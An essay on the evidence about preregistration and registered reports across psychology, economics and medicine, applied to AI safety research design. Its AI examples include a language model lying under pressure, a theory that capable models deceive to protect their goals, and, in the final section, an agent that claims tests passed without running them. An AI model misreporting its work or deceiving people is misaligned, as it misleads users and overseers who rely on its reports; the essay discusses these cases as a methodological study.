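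Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, p-hacking or both. Their comparison can't separate these effects, because a registered report restricts the analysis and guarantees publication at the same time. Psychologists may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses. Many early registered reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted. This could explain much of the 44%, but it doesn't explain the 96% in ordinary articles.

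In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) compared 900 ordinary articles from 90 journals with preregistered articles, including some registered reports. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.36 in the ordinary articles and 0.16 in the preregistered ones. A researcher who expects a correlation of 0.36 needs about 58 participants for 80% power, and one who expects 0.16 needs about 300. However, Schäfer and Schwarz did not match the articles by topic, and areas of psychology where preregistration is common may study smaller effects.

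A larger team of psychologists later matched each of 193 preregistered studies with an unregistered one from the same year that cited much of the same literature. They left out registered reports, which makes their study the clearest test of preregistration alone. They found practically no difference in the share of positive results, which was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others, although other writers have cited the study as showing fewer positive results with preregistration. Average effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant.

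The preregistered studies were more likely to include a calculation of the necessary sample size (55%, against 23% of the unregistered studies), and their median sample was larger (216, against 116). Greater power produces more true positives, which could in principle have hidden a fall in false positives, but the team still found no difference after adjusting for sample size.

There are two reasons not to treat this as proof that plain preregistration is useless. The 99% confidence interval is wide enough to allow a fall from 68% to about 55%. The team also had to count differently in the two groups. In preregistered articles they looked up the results for the registered hypotheses, but unregistered articles often don't make clear what the hypotheses were, so they counted nearly every result that the authors hadn't labelled exploratory or a check. This probably explains why their figure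 for ordinary articles is so far below 96%, since minor results are less likely to be significant than the one an article is built around. (The team departed from their own preregistration in this analysis, by leaving out predictions of no effect, and reported the result both ways. It made no difference.)

| Comparison in psychology | What the registered group contained | Positive results, registered | Positive results, ordinary |
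|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues (2021) | Both kinds | 48% | Over 60% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| 193 matched pairs | Plain preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

The share of positive results is lowest where the sample consists entirely of registered reports and highest where it contains none. This is expected if publication bias is a major cause of false positives, because journals can still reject negative results from studies that are only preregistered. However, the figures for ordinary articles range from less than 70% to 96%, depending heavily on how results are counted, so the 44% and the 69% are not directly comparable.

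### Registration and analysis plans in economics

Economists have asked whether the amount of detail in a plan matters. Many register little more than an experiment's design and main outcomes. Others add a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the variables, statistical models and treatment of the data before the results are in. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce P-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined the two separately, using 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021.

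Brodeur and colleagues report that registration alone made no meaningful difference to the distribution of results, but that studies with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Decker and Ottaviani report that Abrams, Libgober and List (2023) also found no effect of registration in a random sample of economics trials.

This seems to conflict with the drug trials, where a brief registration was associated with cleaner p-values. One plausible reason is that drug trials leave fewer choices open. Companies have to convince a regulator, the methods of analysis are fairly standard, and the choice of main outcome may be the largest freedom left. Naming that outcome in a registry therefore removes much of the remaining flexibility. An economist who has named an outcome can still choose among many control variables, subgroups and models.

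### Who preregisters, and what they test

In nearly all of these comparisons, researchers chose whether to register. Careful researchers may be more likely to register and might have produced fewer false positives anyway, which would make preregistration look more effective than it is. Self-selection could also make it look less effective. Researchers who expect others to doubt their results may preregister for protection, and psychologists earned badges and sometimes $1,000 prizes for publishing preregistered studies, which could attract people with little interest in the method.

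One way to reduce the problem is to compare work by the same people, as Decker and Ottaviani did with sponsors. In psychology, the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes a study in which reviewers rated registered reports and ordinary articles by the same lead authors or from the same journals. The registered reports did better on rigour and quality. Courtney Soderberg, who co-led the study, called this approach the strongest short of a randomised trial, but said the evidence was preliminary.

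Even the same researcher may choose different formats for different ideas. Someone who is confident of a positive result may see no reason to spend months in stage 1 review, while someone testing an unlikely hypothesis has a lot to gain from a journal that promises to publish a null result. Registered reports would then test more false hypotheses, and so report fewer positive results, even if the format did nothing to curb p-hacking. Matching studies by question rather than by author at least partly corrects for this. Among the studies that did so, Dechartres and colleagues found an uncertain difference, and the comparison of 193 pairs found no difference in the share of positive results.

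### The randomised trial of registered reports

Random assignment would settle much of this, because the researchers and hypotheses in the two groups would be alike on average. In September 2022 the Center for Open Science received a grant from the US National Science Foundation to run such a trial. HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*, an entry in a database of government grants, lists a total of $750,000 and an end date of August 2026. The Center originally planned to work with journals.

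The Center for Open Science set up a trial that uses data from the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries. Researchers can get each year's data early if they submit either a preregistration or a stage 1 registered report. Those who volunteer for the trial let the Center choose between the two at random and then answer a survey every three months, according to the Center's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports*.

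This design can show what registered reports add to preregistration, but not what preregistration itself achieves, because no group works without a plan. Participants may also switch from a registered report to a preregistration if the registered report doesn't work out, which would reduce the difference between the groups. The Center describes the trial as mainly about researchers' experiences and how long each route takes, so false positives are not its main subject. The Center appears to have announced no results.

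The same grant supports experiments on a smaller change called Registered Revisions. When reviewers ask for new data or analyses, some authors can submit a plan for the extra work, and the journal accepts the article in principle if it approves the plan. The other authors revise as usual. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* reports that, by the end of May 2025, the Center had randomised 24 manuscripts in a pilot at seven journals, and 5 had received a final decision. The main outcome is the time from submission to decision, though the Center also records how often authors report null results.

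A trial would need around 190 completed articles to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in positive results from 50% to 30%. *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review* (Haber, Errington and colleagues, 2024) lists sample size, logistics, ethics and attachment to existing practice among the main obstacles to experiments on journal policy. More than twenty years after the medical editors announced their rule, there is still no randomised evidence on whether committing to a plan reduces false positives.

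### What compulsion, detail and early acceptance each do

Until such evidence exists, other fields need to apply these observational results with some care. The evidence suggests that compulsory registration, detailed plans and acceptance before results are known address different parts of the problem.

Voluntary registration attracts people who were already willing to commit, so readers learn little about everyone else. Medicine's mandatory rules brought in many sponsors who would probably not have volunteered, and gave outsiders a list of trials to check against the published literature. But the rules left gaps wherever nobody enforced them, and the suspicious p-values appeared in trials with long delays in registration.

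The more detailed a preregistration is, the less freedom researchers have after registering. An AI safety experiment, with its choice of prompts, model versions and scoring rules, is more like an economics experiment than a drug trial. A short entry that names a hypothesis and a benchmark would therefore probably do little to reduce false positives, while a full analysis plan might do much more.

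A company could register every safety evaluation in full detail and follow each plan exactly, then publish only the reassuring ones. Registered reports are designed to prevent this by having studies accepted for publication before the results are known. The 44% figure from psychology has confounds, but it is the best available indication of how different a literature can look when researchers use registered reports.

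## How do registered plans fail?

Most of the comparisons in medicine and psychology counted a study as registered if it had a dated plan, regardless of what the plan contained or whether the researchers followed it. When other researchers compared such plans with the published articles, they found that many plans were vague, late or different from what the authors reported. This may be one reason registration alone has often made so little measurable difference.

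### Outcome switching

Suppose a company registers deaths as the main outcome of a heart trial, finds no difference in deaths, and publishes an article about hospital admissions, which happened to fall. If the article doesn't mention the change, this is outcome switching. Readers can detect it only by comparing the article's outcomes with those in the version of the registry entry that was current before the trial began.

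Mathieu and colleagues (2009) compared registered and published outcomes for 323 published trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Only 147 had an adequate registration, made before the trial ended and stating a clear main outcome. In 46 of these (31%), the registered and published outcomes differed. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the difference in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result. If the differences were clerical errors, they would presumably have favoured significant results only about half the time.

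*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked secondary as well as main outcomes in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The team judged the trials' reporting against CONSORT, guidelines that 585 journals endorse. CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome after a trial starts if they declare the change and give reasons, so the team counted declared changes as correct reporting.

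| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) | 13 | 18 of 22 | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
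| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies between their registered and reported outcomes. The articles left out 45% of the 818 registered secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new. The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, some only online, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish one.

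Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the team one to seven hours per trial. They and the editors of *JAMA* also said they lacked the space to report every registered outcome, although the articles included an average of 5.4 new ones each. The *Annals* editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that plans can turn out to be wrong. Plans can be wrong, but CONSORT requires only that authors declare any changes to them.

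In a companion paper on the replies from 20 teams of trialists, Goldacre and colleagues describe a more serious disagreement about timing. The researchers behind one trial of blood pressure drugs argued that they had listed all their outcomes before unblinding, when they learned which patients had received which drug. This is a reasonable defence of the result, because a change made before unblinding in a properly blinded trial can't favour the drug. But it doesn't excuse leaving the change out of the article, because readers then can't judge whether it was innocent. The outcomes listed on ClinicalTrials.gov also differed between February and July 2015, and neither set matched the protocol dated June.

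The count of 365 depends partly on how one defines an outcome. Another team objected that COMPare had counted each time point at which the team measured depression and anxiety as a separate outcome, which accounted for 21 of the additions. This objection applies less to the figures for main outcomes, which agree fairly well with earlier work. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 studies in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a main outcome was 31%. In the eight studies that also examined statistical significance, the switching favoured significant results in about half the trials, a weaker pattern than Mathieu and colleagues found.

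### Vague plans

If a plan doesn't define the outcome clearly, readers can't tell whether the researcher later switched it. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, say that a good plan should be specific (it covers every stage of the research), precise (each part has only one interpretation) and exhaustive (it rules out doing anything else). "We will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale" fails all three tests, because the researcher could still drop some of the questions or combine the answers in whichever way gives the best result.

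Bakker and colleagues scored 105 plans from OSF on how well they restricted 29 researcher degrees of freedom. Scores ran from 0, if the plan left the choice completely open, to 3, if it settled the choice and excluded every alternative. About half of the plans used a form with hardly any instructions, and the rest used a structured form with 26 questions. The median score was 0.57 for the unstructured plans and 0.81 for the structured ones. A randomly chosen structured plan would outscore a randomly chosen unstructured one about three times in four. The highest score among all 105 plans was 1.47 out of 3.

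The scoring was strict, since a score of 3 usually required an explicit promise not to do anything else, but many of the gaps were basic. For example, 85% of the unstructured plans and 58% of the structured plans did not mention outliers. Two coders reading the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

A vague hypothesis becomes more useful as its author specifies more results that would contradict it. In the invented example below, researchers want to know whether training a language model on examples of honesty makes it more honest when a user pressures it to lie.

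| Version of the hypothesis | What the change rules out | What the researchers can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Honesty training affects how the model behaves under pressure. | Almost nothing | The direction, the behaviour and the measure |
| 2. Honesty training makes the model lie less under pressure. | An increase in lying | The prompts, the definition of a lie and the treatment of refusals |
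| 3. On the 500 prompts in the attached file, the trained model will lie less often than the original model. The attached grading script will identify lies and count refusals as honest. | Other prompts, graders and rules for refusals | The size of the drop, the statistical test, reruns and exclusions |
| 4. As version 3, but the rate will fall by at least 5 percentage points, with p < 0.05 on McNemar's test (for paired yes-or-no results). We will run each prompt once per model, exclude no answers and judge the hypothesis on no other measure. | Small or non-significant drops, reruns, exclusions and substitute measures | Very little |

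Someone who registered version 2 and had three sets of prompts, two graders and two ways of counting refusals could run 12 analyses that all fit the plan. If the training did nothing and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46%. The analyses would overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but probably still well above 5%.

### Undisclosed deviations

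Researchers can also write a clear plan and then depart from it without telling readers. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined all 23 articles that received a "Preregistered" badge from *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017, which had 38 plans between them. They excluded 11 plans, four because they couldn't be sure of finding the final version and seven because the plan lacked basic details such as the sample size or the analysis.

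Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 (89%) had at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed. Undisclosed deviations were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies).

Claesen and colleagues treated all deviations alike and did not check whether they changed the results, so these numbers don't mean that 89% of the studies were p-hacked. When the team wrote to the original authors, some explained that reviewers had asked for the changes. Others said they had thought a detail too trivial to mention, such as removing duplicate internet addresses. After reading the replies, the team revised 14 of its 162 judgements, and the two sides still disagreed about eight more.

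The sample is small and comes from psychologists who were new to the practice, so some improvement since then seems likely. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies registered between 2017 and 2020. Plans became more specific over that period and researchers followed them more closely, but 65% of the studies still had undisclosed deviations from the plans.

Checks of this kind tend to favor vague plans. Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was ambiguous, and the reviewers of the gambling studies could not judge adherence for about 41% of the items they scored. Reviewers could detect deviations from version 4 of the honesty hypothesis much more easily than deviations from the vaguer version 1. Counting deviations without also scoring how specific the plans were would therefore reward researchers who register vague plans.

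### Late registration

Retrospective registration, which means registering a study after it has begun, is common in medicine despite the journals' rule. *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials* (Taylor and Gorman, 2022) reports that studies of registered clinical trials find between one third and two thirds were registered after they started. *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations* found that 56% of 376 German studies, most of them trials, had been registered in advance.

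The harm from registering a study late depends on what the researchers knew when they registered. Someone who registers a blinded trial two weeks after enrolling the first patient has probably learned nothing that could affect the plan. After the trial has ended, though, researchers may know the result and can register it as a prediction. Of the 323 trials in Mathieu and colleagues' sample, 48 (15%) were registered only after completion.

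In medicine, late registration is fairly easy to detect because registries record both the registration date and the trial's start date. A researcher could give a false start date, but ethics approval and patient enrolment leave records with other people. Psychologists who preregister on OSF often only have to state that they have not yet collected or looked at the data. If that statement is false, the time stamp is still genuine and the article will still match the plan, because the researcher wrote the plan to fit the result.

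### Registrations that nobody sees

A researcher can also register several plans before running an experiment and cite only the one that turns out right. Suppose a psychologist files one plan predicting that a treatment will improve memory and another predicting that it will harm memory. If each plan specifies a one-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is 10%, yet the published article will show a clear prediction, registered before the experiment, and no deviations from the plan.

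Comparing an article with its plan can't reveal whether the researcher filed several plans in order to choose among them, and the researcher can keep the other plans private. There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how often this happens. Registered studies with no article are common. The German researchers found published articles for only 115 of their 376 studies, though some of the others may have been abandoned or unfinished for ordinary reasons.

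### The retraction of a paper about rigour

In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable" in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had spent six years making 16 discoveries and repeating one another's experiments with large samples, preregistration and open materials. On average, the effects in independent replications were 97% as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50% in earlier replication projects. The Center for Open Science presented this as a proof of concept for its approach in a blog post about the article, *the reforms are working*. The Center's director, Brian Nosek, led one of the laboratories, and Leif Nelson, one of the three psychologists behind the original simulations of p-hacking, led another.

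The authors stated in the article that they had preregistered all the analyses, both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer disputed this in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. They pointed out that the project was originally meant to study the "decline effect", the idea that effects shrink as scientists keep studying them. They found no plan to measure replicability or to connect it with rigorous methods.

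Jessica (2023), a computer scientist who blogs under her first name, then went through the project's files. In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, she reports finding two plans for the overall analysis. The 2018 plan described an analysis that ended up in the appendix, and the 2019 plan described exploratory work that did not appear in the article. The team uploaded the main analysis about a year later. The missing plan for the main analysis mattered because replicability can be defined in several ways. Protzko and colleagues counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the predicted direction, whether or not it agreed with the original test, and they included laboratories' replications of their own findings.

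The journal retracted the article in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which lists the lack of preregistration for the main claim, misstatement of the project's original hypotheses, incomplete reporting, and the choice of outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". (She was a reviewer in the investigation and had supported retraction.)

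*Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes the retracted paper's authors as saying, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They also posted plans for a new submission and said they were interested in learning more about the project's pilot studies. A co-author of the critique disputed that this was an embarrassing mistake, arguing that the paper had obscured the study's original purpose. Andrew Gelman agreed that the article had serious problems, but noted that plenty of published research has the same problems and journals almost never retract it.

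The retraction shows that readers can learn little from a claim of preregistration when nobody opens the files. The plans existed and had genuine dates, but they were for a different question, and critics outside the project had to establish this after publication. The retraction doesn't show that the 16 effects were false or that preregistration makes findings less replicable.

### When to depart from a plan

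Sticking to a plan can make a study worse. Claesen and colleagues write that following a plan would be bad statistical judgement if the data violate the assumptions of the planned test or the plan contains a mistake. One team in their sample had planned to analyse two outcome measures together, but analysed them separately after finding that they were not highly correlated. This gave a simpler and more direct test of the team's competing hypotheses. The team explained the change in the article, so readers could decide whether they agreed with it.

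Readers most need to know whether the researchers had already seen any outcomes when they made the change. If they had, even an obviously right correction deserves some suspicion, because people search harder for errors when they dislike an answer. Reporting the result with and without the change can help. In another of the studies, the authors excluded four participants who had clearly not followed the instructions, said that the plan did not cover this exclusion, and reported that including them made no difference.

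A useful record of a deviation fits in a small table. In the honesty experiment, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | The grading script scores all 500 answers from each model. |
| What we did | We scored 30 answers by hand because a length limit had cut them off. |
| What we knew | We found the problem in the logs before calculating either model's rate of lying. The person scoring did not know which model had written each answer. |
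| Reason | The script counts any unfinished answer as a lie. |
| Result with the change | Lying fell by 7 percentage points. |
| Result under the original plan | Lying fell by 4 percentage points. |

The deviation matters a great deal here because it moves the result across the registered threshold of 5 points. Readers may still accept the deviation, given its reason and timing, but they would be right to want a second experiment with a corrected script.

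### Better forms and better checks

Structured forms are the remedy with the most direct evidence. Bakker and colleagues found that these forms helped most where they included a specific question. For example, 85% of the unstructured plans gave no criteria for drawing conclusions from the tests, compared with 2% of the structured ones. However, researchers chose which form to use, and those who used the structured form were competing for $1,000 prizes and had staff at the Center for Open Science check that their answers were complete. Some of the difference may come from the prize or the check. In the *Psychological Science* sample, Claesen and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 31 plans written without a template, but none of the seven based on one.

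There is less evidence for deviation tables. They make an honest researcher's changes easier to assess, but they rely on the researcher to notice and list every change. Many of the authors Claesen and colleagues contacted had not regarded their changes as deviations.

Reviewers could compare the plan with the article before publication. Editors at two of the journals in the COMPare study said they already did this, but the articles they published still contained many undeclared changes. Claesen and colleagues expect registered reports to do better because reviewers have already approved the plan, but they cite a 2018 study by Hardwicke and Ioannidis, which found that some approved plans were not available to readers. Few unpaid reviewers will also spend the several extra hours needed to check each article.

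Software could make the comparison take much less work. *Demo Output Preview* is a sample report from a program that goes through a study item by item, places quotations from the plan and the article side by side, and assesses whether they agree. The sample gives no measure of the program's accuracy. The 14 revised judgements suggest that people find the task hard too, so such a program would be most useful for pointing a reviewer to passages worth reading. Neither people nor software can tell from comparing the documents whether someone wrote the plan after seeing the results.

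### When an experiment takes minutes

That limitation matters more in AI research, where many experiments take minutes. A researcher can run twenty versions of a ten-minute evaluation in a morning, write and register a plan for the one that worked, and run it again. The registration and the log of the final run will have genuine dates in the right order. If the researcher uses the same prompts and random seed, the final run may reproduce the earlier result exactly. Without technical proof that no earlier run took place, readers have to trust the researcher.

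Filing several plans also becomes more tempting. A psychologist who wants to test ten registered hypotheses has to recruit participants for each one, while an AI researcher can test all ten within a couple of hours and leave nine of the plans private. Outcome switching becomes easier too, because adding another benchmark takes little work, but readers can still catch both this and undisclosed deviations by reading the plan.

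Because the honesty experiment is quick to run, sceptics can also repeat it with newly written prompts. But they need access to both models, and companies often withdraw old models or never release the versions they tested.

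## Can preregistration help when theory is weak or the work is exploratory?

A researcher can register a precise plan, follow it exactly and still learn little because the prediction is only loosely connected to the theory behind it. Around 2020, several psychologists and statisticians argued that this loose connection was a more basic problem in psychology than p-hacking, and that preregistration would not solve it. AI safety researchers have the same problem because they have no agreed theory of when a model will deceive people.

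### Predictions that a theory does not require

*Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* (Oberauer and Lewandowsky, 2019) distinguishes theory-testing research from discovery-oriented research. In theory-testing research, the hypothesis follows from the theory, so a failed prediction counts against the theory. In discovery-oriented research, the theory only suggests where to look.

Embodiment priming, the idea that bodily states and movements activate related abstract concepts, is an example of discovery-oriented research. Psychologists tested whether turning rolls of kitchen paper clockwise makes people more open to new experiences, and whether holding hot coffee makes a stranger seem "warmer". Neither effect held up in replications. But the theory doesn't specify which movements affect which judgements, so its supporters can blame a failed replication on the choice of movement or questionnaire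 and try another.

Oberauer and Lewandowsky work through an example in which the theory has a 50% chance of being true, and each study has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. In the discovery-oriented case, a given effect has a 10% chance of being real if the theory is true and a 2% chance if it is false. In the theory-testing case, those chances are 100% and 20%.

| | Discovery-oriented | Theory-testing |
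|---|---|---|
| Chance that the effect is real, before the study | 6% | 60% |
| Chance that the effect is real, after a positive result | 51% | 96% |
| Chance that the theory is true, after a positive result | 66% | 80% |
| Chance that the theory is true, after a negative result | 48% | 20% |

These figures already assume a single planned test and no p-hacking, so preregistration can't improve them. Nearly half of the positive results in discovery-oriented research would still be false, and a negative result would barely affect confidence in the theory.

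A registered prediction can be weaker evidence for a theory than an unplanned finding. In one of Oberauer and Lewandowsky's scenarios, a researcher registers the prediction that jumping over a gap in the floor will make people more religious, by priming the idea of a "leap of faith", and gets a significant result. Another researcher is exploring data from a memory experiment and notices that people tend to confuse word pairs that were close together in the list. He then learns that an established class of memory theories implies exactly this. Oberauer and Lewandowsky consider the second finding stronger support for its theory, and they seem right, because anyone can check that the theories already existed and imply the result. The support would be weaker if he had adjusted a theory to fit the finding.

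They still recommend preregistration to protect against hindsight bias and selective analysis. They object to treating a registered guess as strong evidence when nobody has given a good reason for the guess.

A weak theory is easier to test if researchers register every experiment in their search for an effect. Suppose they register 100 different discovery-oriented experiments and report them all. With the figures above, they should expect about 12.5 positive results if the theory is true and 6.5 if it is false. If the experiments are independent, 12 positive results would raise the probability of the theory from 50% to about 88%, and six would lower it to about 9%. This could be useful in AI safety, where a theory might imply that capable models will sometimes deceive people to protect their goals, without specifying when. Testing a hundred registered scenarios could produce serious evidence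 against such a theory, which a single scenario could not.

### Does writing a plan improve the theory?

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) reject a strong and a weak argument for preregistration. The strong argument is that it solves statistical problems, such as the rising chance of a false positive when researchers run many tests. They reply that the value of a test depends entirely on how well the statistical model represents the theory. The weak argument is that planning nudges researchers to think harder about their theories and methods, but Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect this to produce better theories.

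The paper's original title was "Preregistration is redundant, at best". In *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi explain that they meant only that preregistration is not diagnostic of good science.

Another of Oberauer and Lewandowsky's scenarios supports the point about theory. A researcher registers a prediction, and the experiment confirms it. A colleague then turns the theory into a computer simulation and finds that the theory can't produce the predicted result. The experiment's result is therefore evidence against the theory, and registering the prediction did not reveal that it didn't follow from the theory.

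The reply to the strong argument is less convincing. In lecture slides, the psychologist Daniël Lakens (2025) quotes Szollosi and colleagues as writing that "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary". That may be true in a field with precise theories, but psychology has few. *The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020) quotes Denny Borsboom, who describes a near absence of unambiguously formalised theory in the field. Haeffel (2022) cites a review of *Psychological Science* between 2009 and 2019 that found explicit tests of a theory's predictions in only 15% of articles. Where no theory dictates the comparisons, researchers can choose among them after seeing the data.

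Lakens defends preregistration because it lets readers judge how severely, in Deborah Mayo's sense, a study tested its claim. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, supports full reporting and the registration of sampling plans. This defence doesn't require a good theory. Even if nobody can explain why a training method makes a model more honest, readers want to know whether the study could easily have found an effect that wasn't there.

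On the weak argument, Nosek and colleagues report that researchers can find writing a plan jarring because they discover how many of their past decisions depended on the data. They suggest practising on simulated data and drafting the methods and results sections in advance. These exercises could well improve a study's methods, but it is harder to see how they would improve a theory. The vague plans that Bakker and colleagues scored suggest that many researchers don't think through even the methods.

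### Valid tests without a plan

Some advocates of preregistration have argued that a hypothesis test is valid only if researchers use the data once. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is false as a general rule, and criticizes reformers for often making such claims without proof. An ordinary t-test, for instance, uses the same sample to estimate both an average and how much the observations vary. Researchers can even take the hypothesis from the data, as long as the test accounts for how they chose it.

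Suppose a researcher compares two groups, sees which has the higher average, and then runs a one-sided test of whether that group's true average is higher. The usual cutoff of 1.645 standard errors, meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, would give 10% here because a chance difference in either direction can produce a positive result. Raising the cutoff to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5% without preregistration.

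Devezer and colleagues also show by simulation that a registered test can be invalid. If the plan assumes normally distributed data and the data aren't normal, a researcher who follows the plan strictly can get too many false positives. They warn that registering a bad analysis adds "a superficial veneer of rigor".

Their mathematics is right, but researchers can make the correction only if they know how their choice depended on the data. They know this when they follow a clear rule, such as "test whichever group is higher." But someone who looked at several graphs, dropped a condition that seemed odd and gradually settled on a hypothesis usually can't state the rule they followed, and readers can't reconstruct it. Committing to the hypothesis in advance avoids the problem. *The torture of straw men*, a reply on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, goes further and argues that both frequentist and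 Bayesian statistics provide a basis for distinguishing foresight from searching the data.

### Exploration and model building

Rubin (2025) points out that statisticians and philosophers of science have no agreed formal definition of the difference between confirmatory and exploratory analysis. The distinction is hardest to apply in work that moves back and forth between the two. Danielle Navarro, who develops computational models of learning and reasoning, writes in *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* that using preregistration to make the research process transparent causes her the most trouble.

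A modeller typically writes a program that imitates how people perform a task, compares its output with their answers, changes the program and tries again. A plan written on the first day can't describe versions that nobody has thought of yet. Readers would probably learn more from a dated log of every version, including the failures.

Modellers also have degrees of freedom that an ordinary analysis plan may not cover. Oberauer and Lewandowsky describe a theory of visual memory in which the objects a person is trying to remember share a fixed number of memory units. The theory implies that precision falls with the square root of the number of objects (an exponent of 0.5). Some later versions let the exponent vary and fit the data better, but the exact curve no longer follows from the theory. One remedy, which Oberauer and Lewandowsky compare to preregistration, is to estimate such a parameter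 from one data set and use the result to constrain its value in the next. *Preregistration in diverse contexts* provides a template for researchers applying an existing model.

Nosek and colleagues argue that researchers can also preregister an exploratory analysis without predicting anything. Someone who plans to look at 40 correlations can list them all, and readers will then know that about two would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Alternatively, they recommend splitting the data, exploring one part freely, and registering a test to run on the other, though this leaves a smaller sample for each stage.

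### Neither necessary nor sufficient

In *Preregistration Is Neither Sufficient nor Necessary for Good Science*, Pham and Oh (2021) argue that consumer research can progress without preregistration, that a preregistered study can still be poor, and that the practice could harm both individual researchers and the field.

In *Pre-registration is a Game Changer*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021) identified 15 claims in the critique and agreed with seven of them and with its title. They replied that random assignment is also neither necessary nor sufficient for good science, yet nobody campaigns against it. Both sides oppose making preregistration compulsory for all empirical research, as did 90.6% of the 181 editorial board members who answered Pham and Oh's survey.

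They disagree more about the drawbacks. Pham and Oh worried that complex analyses would be hard to specify, citing a popular statistics program that offers at least 80 models. Simmons and colleagues answered that researchers only have to name the model they will use. They also addressed the concern that researchers might file several plans and reveal only one, replying that AsPredicted flags similar submissions and that they knew of no attempt to do this in roughly 40,000 registrations. In a rejoinder, *On Not Confusing the Tree of Trustworthy Statistics with the Greater Forest of Good Science*, Pham and Oh agreed that a system of preregistration has potential benefits.

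Simmons and colleagues argue that preregistration should ensure that someone who repeats exactly the same study will get roughly the same result. They concede that it doesn't show the result would hold with different materials, and they think experimenters almost always use too few of them. In AI research, a registered finding about one set of prompts may therefore replicate on those prompts and fail on others.

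### Description and measurement first

Lakens also co-wrote *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (2021) with Anne Scheel and two colleagues. They proposed that, before testing hypotheses, many researchers should define their concepts, develop valid measures and describe the phenomena they want to explain. Someone can therefore defend preregistration and still think that much of a field is testing hypotheses too early. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* argues from a theoretician's perspective that the debate has left too little room for theory.

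Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues write in *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?* (*PLOS Biology*, November 2026) that preregistration can make published research more credible but that few life scientists use it. They ask what is holding it back and whether the format could be adapted to suit researchers better.

Interviews with animal researchers suggest that resistance to preregistration comes partly from inexperience with it. According to *Qualitative study reveals perceived barriers and facilitators of preregistration in animal research*, those who had never preregistered strongly feared that rivals would take their ideas, while those who had done it thought a dated record protected them. Experienced researchers also mentioned better planning and faster writing. A few of those without experience saw no benefit and strongly opposed the practice.

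Whether preregistration helps probably also depends on the kind of work. Much laboratory biology consists of short experiments, each designed in response to the last, so writing a full plan for every step would be a heavy burden. It would be more practical to explore freely and then register the one or two experiments on which the main claim depends. *A call for preregistration of in vitro research*, which covers work outside living organisms, lists choices that such a plan could settle, including the control group, exclusions and the number of replicates. Exploring first and registering the key experiments later would also suit AI safety researchers who begin by trying prompts on a model to see what it does.

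### Which safety claims gain most

Suppose an AI agent tells its user that a program passed all its tests, but the logs show that the agent never ran them. One well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen, whether or not anyone predicted it, so a registered hypothesis would add very little. Readers need the full prompt, the logs and preferably a way to repeat the run.

However, the case doesn't establish why the agent made a false report. The agent might have been deceiving the user, or it might have lost track of which commands it had run. To tell these apart, researchers could compare how often it makes false reports when the user can and can't see the logs. They would then be making a causal claim, and could choose among many scenarios, measures and exclusions to support it.

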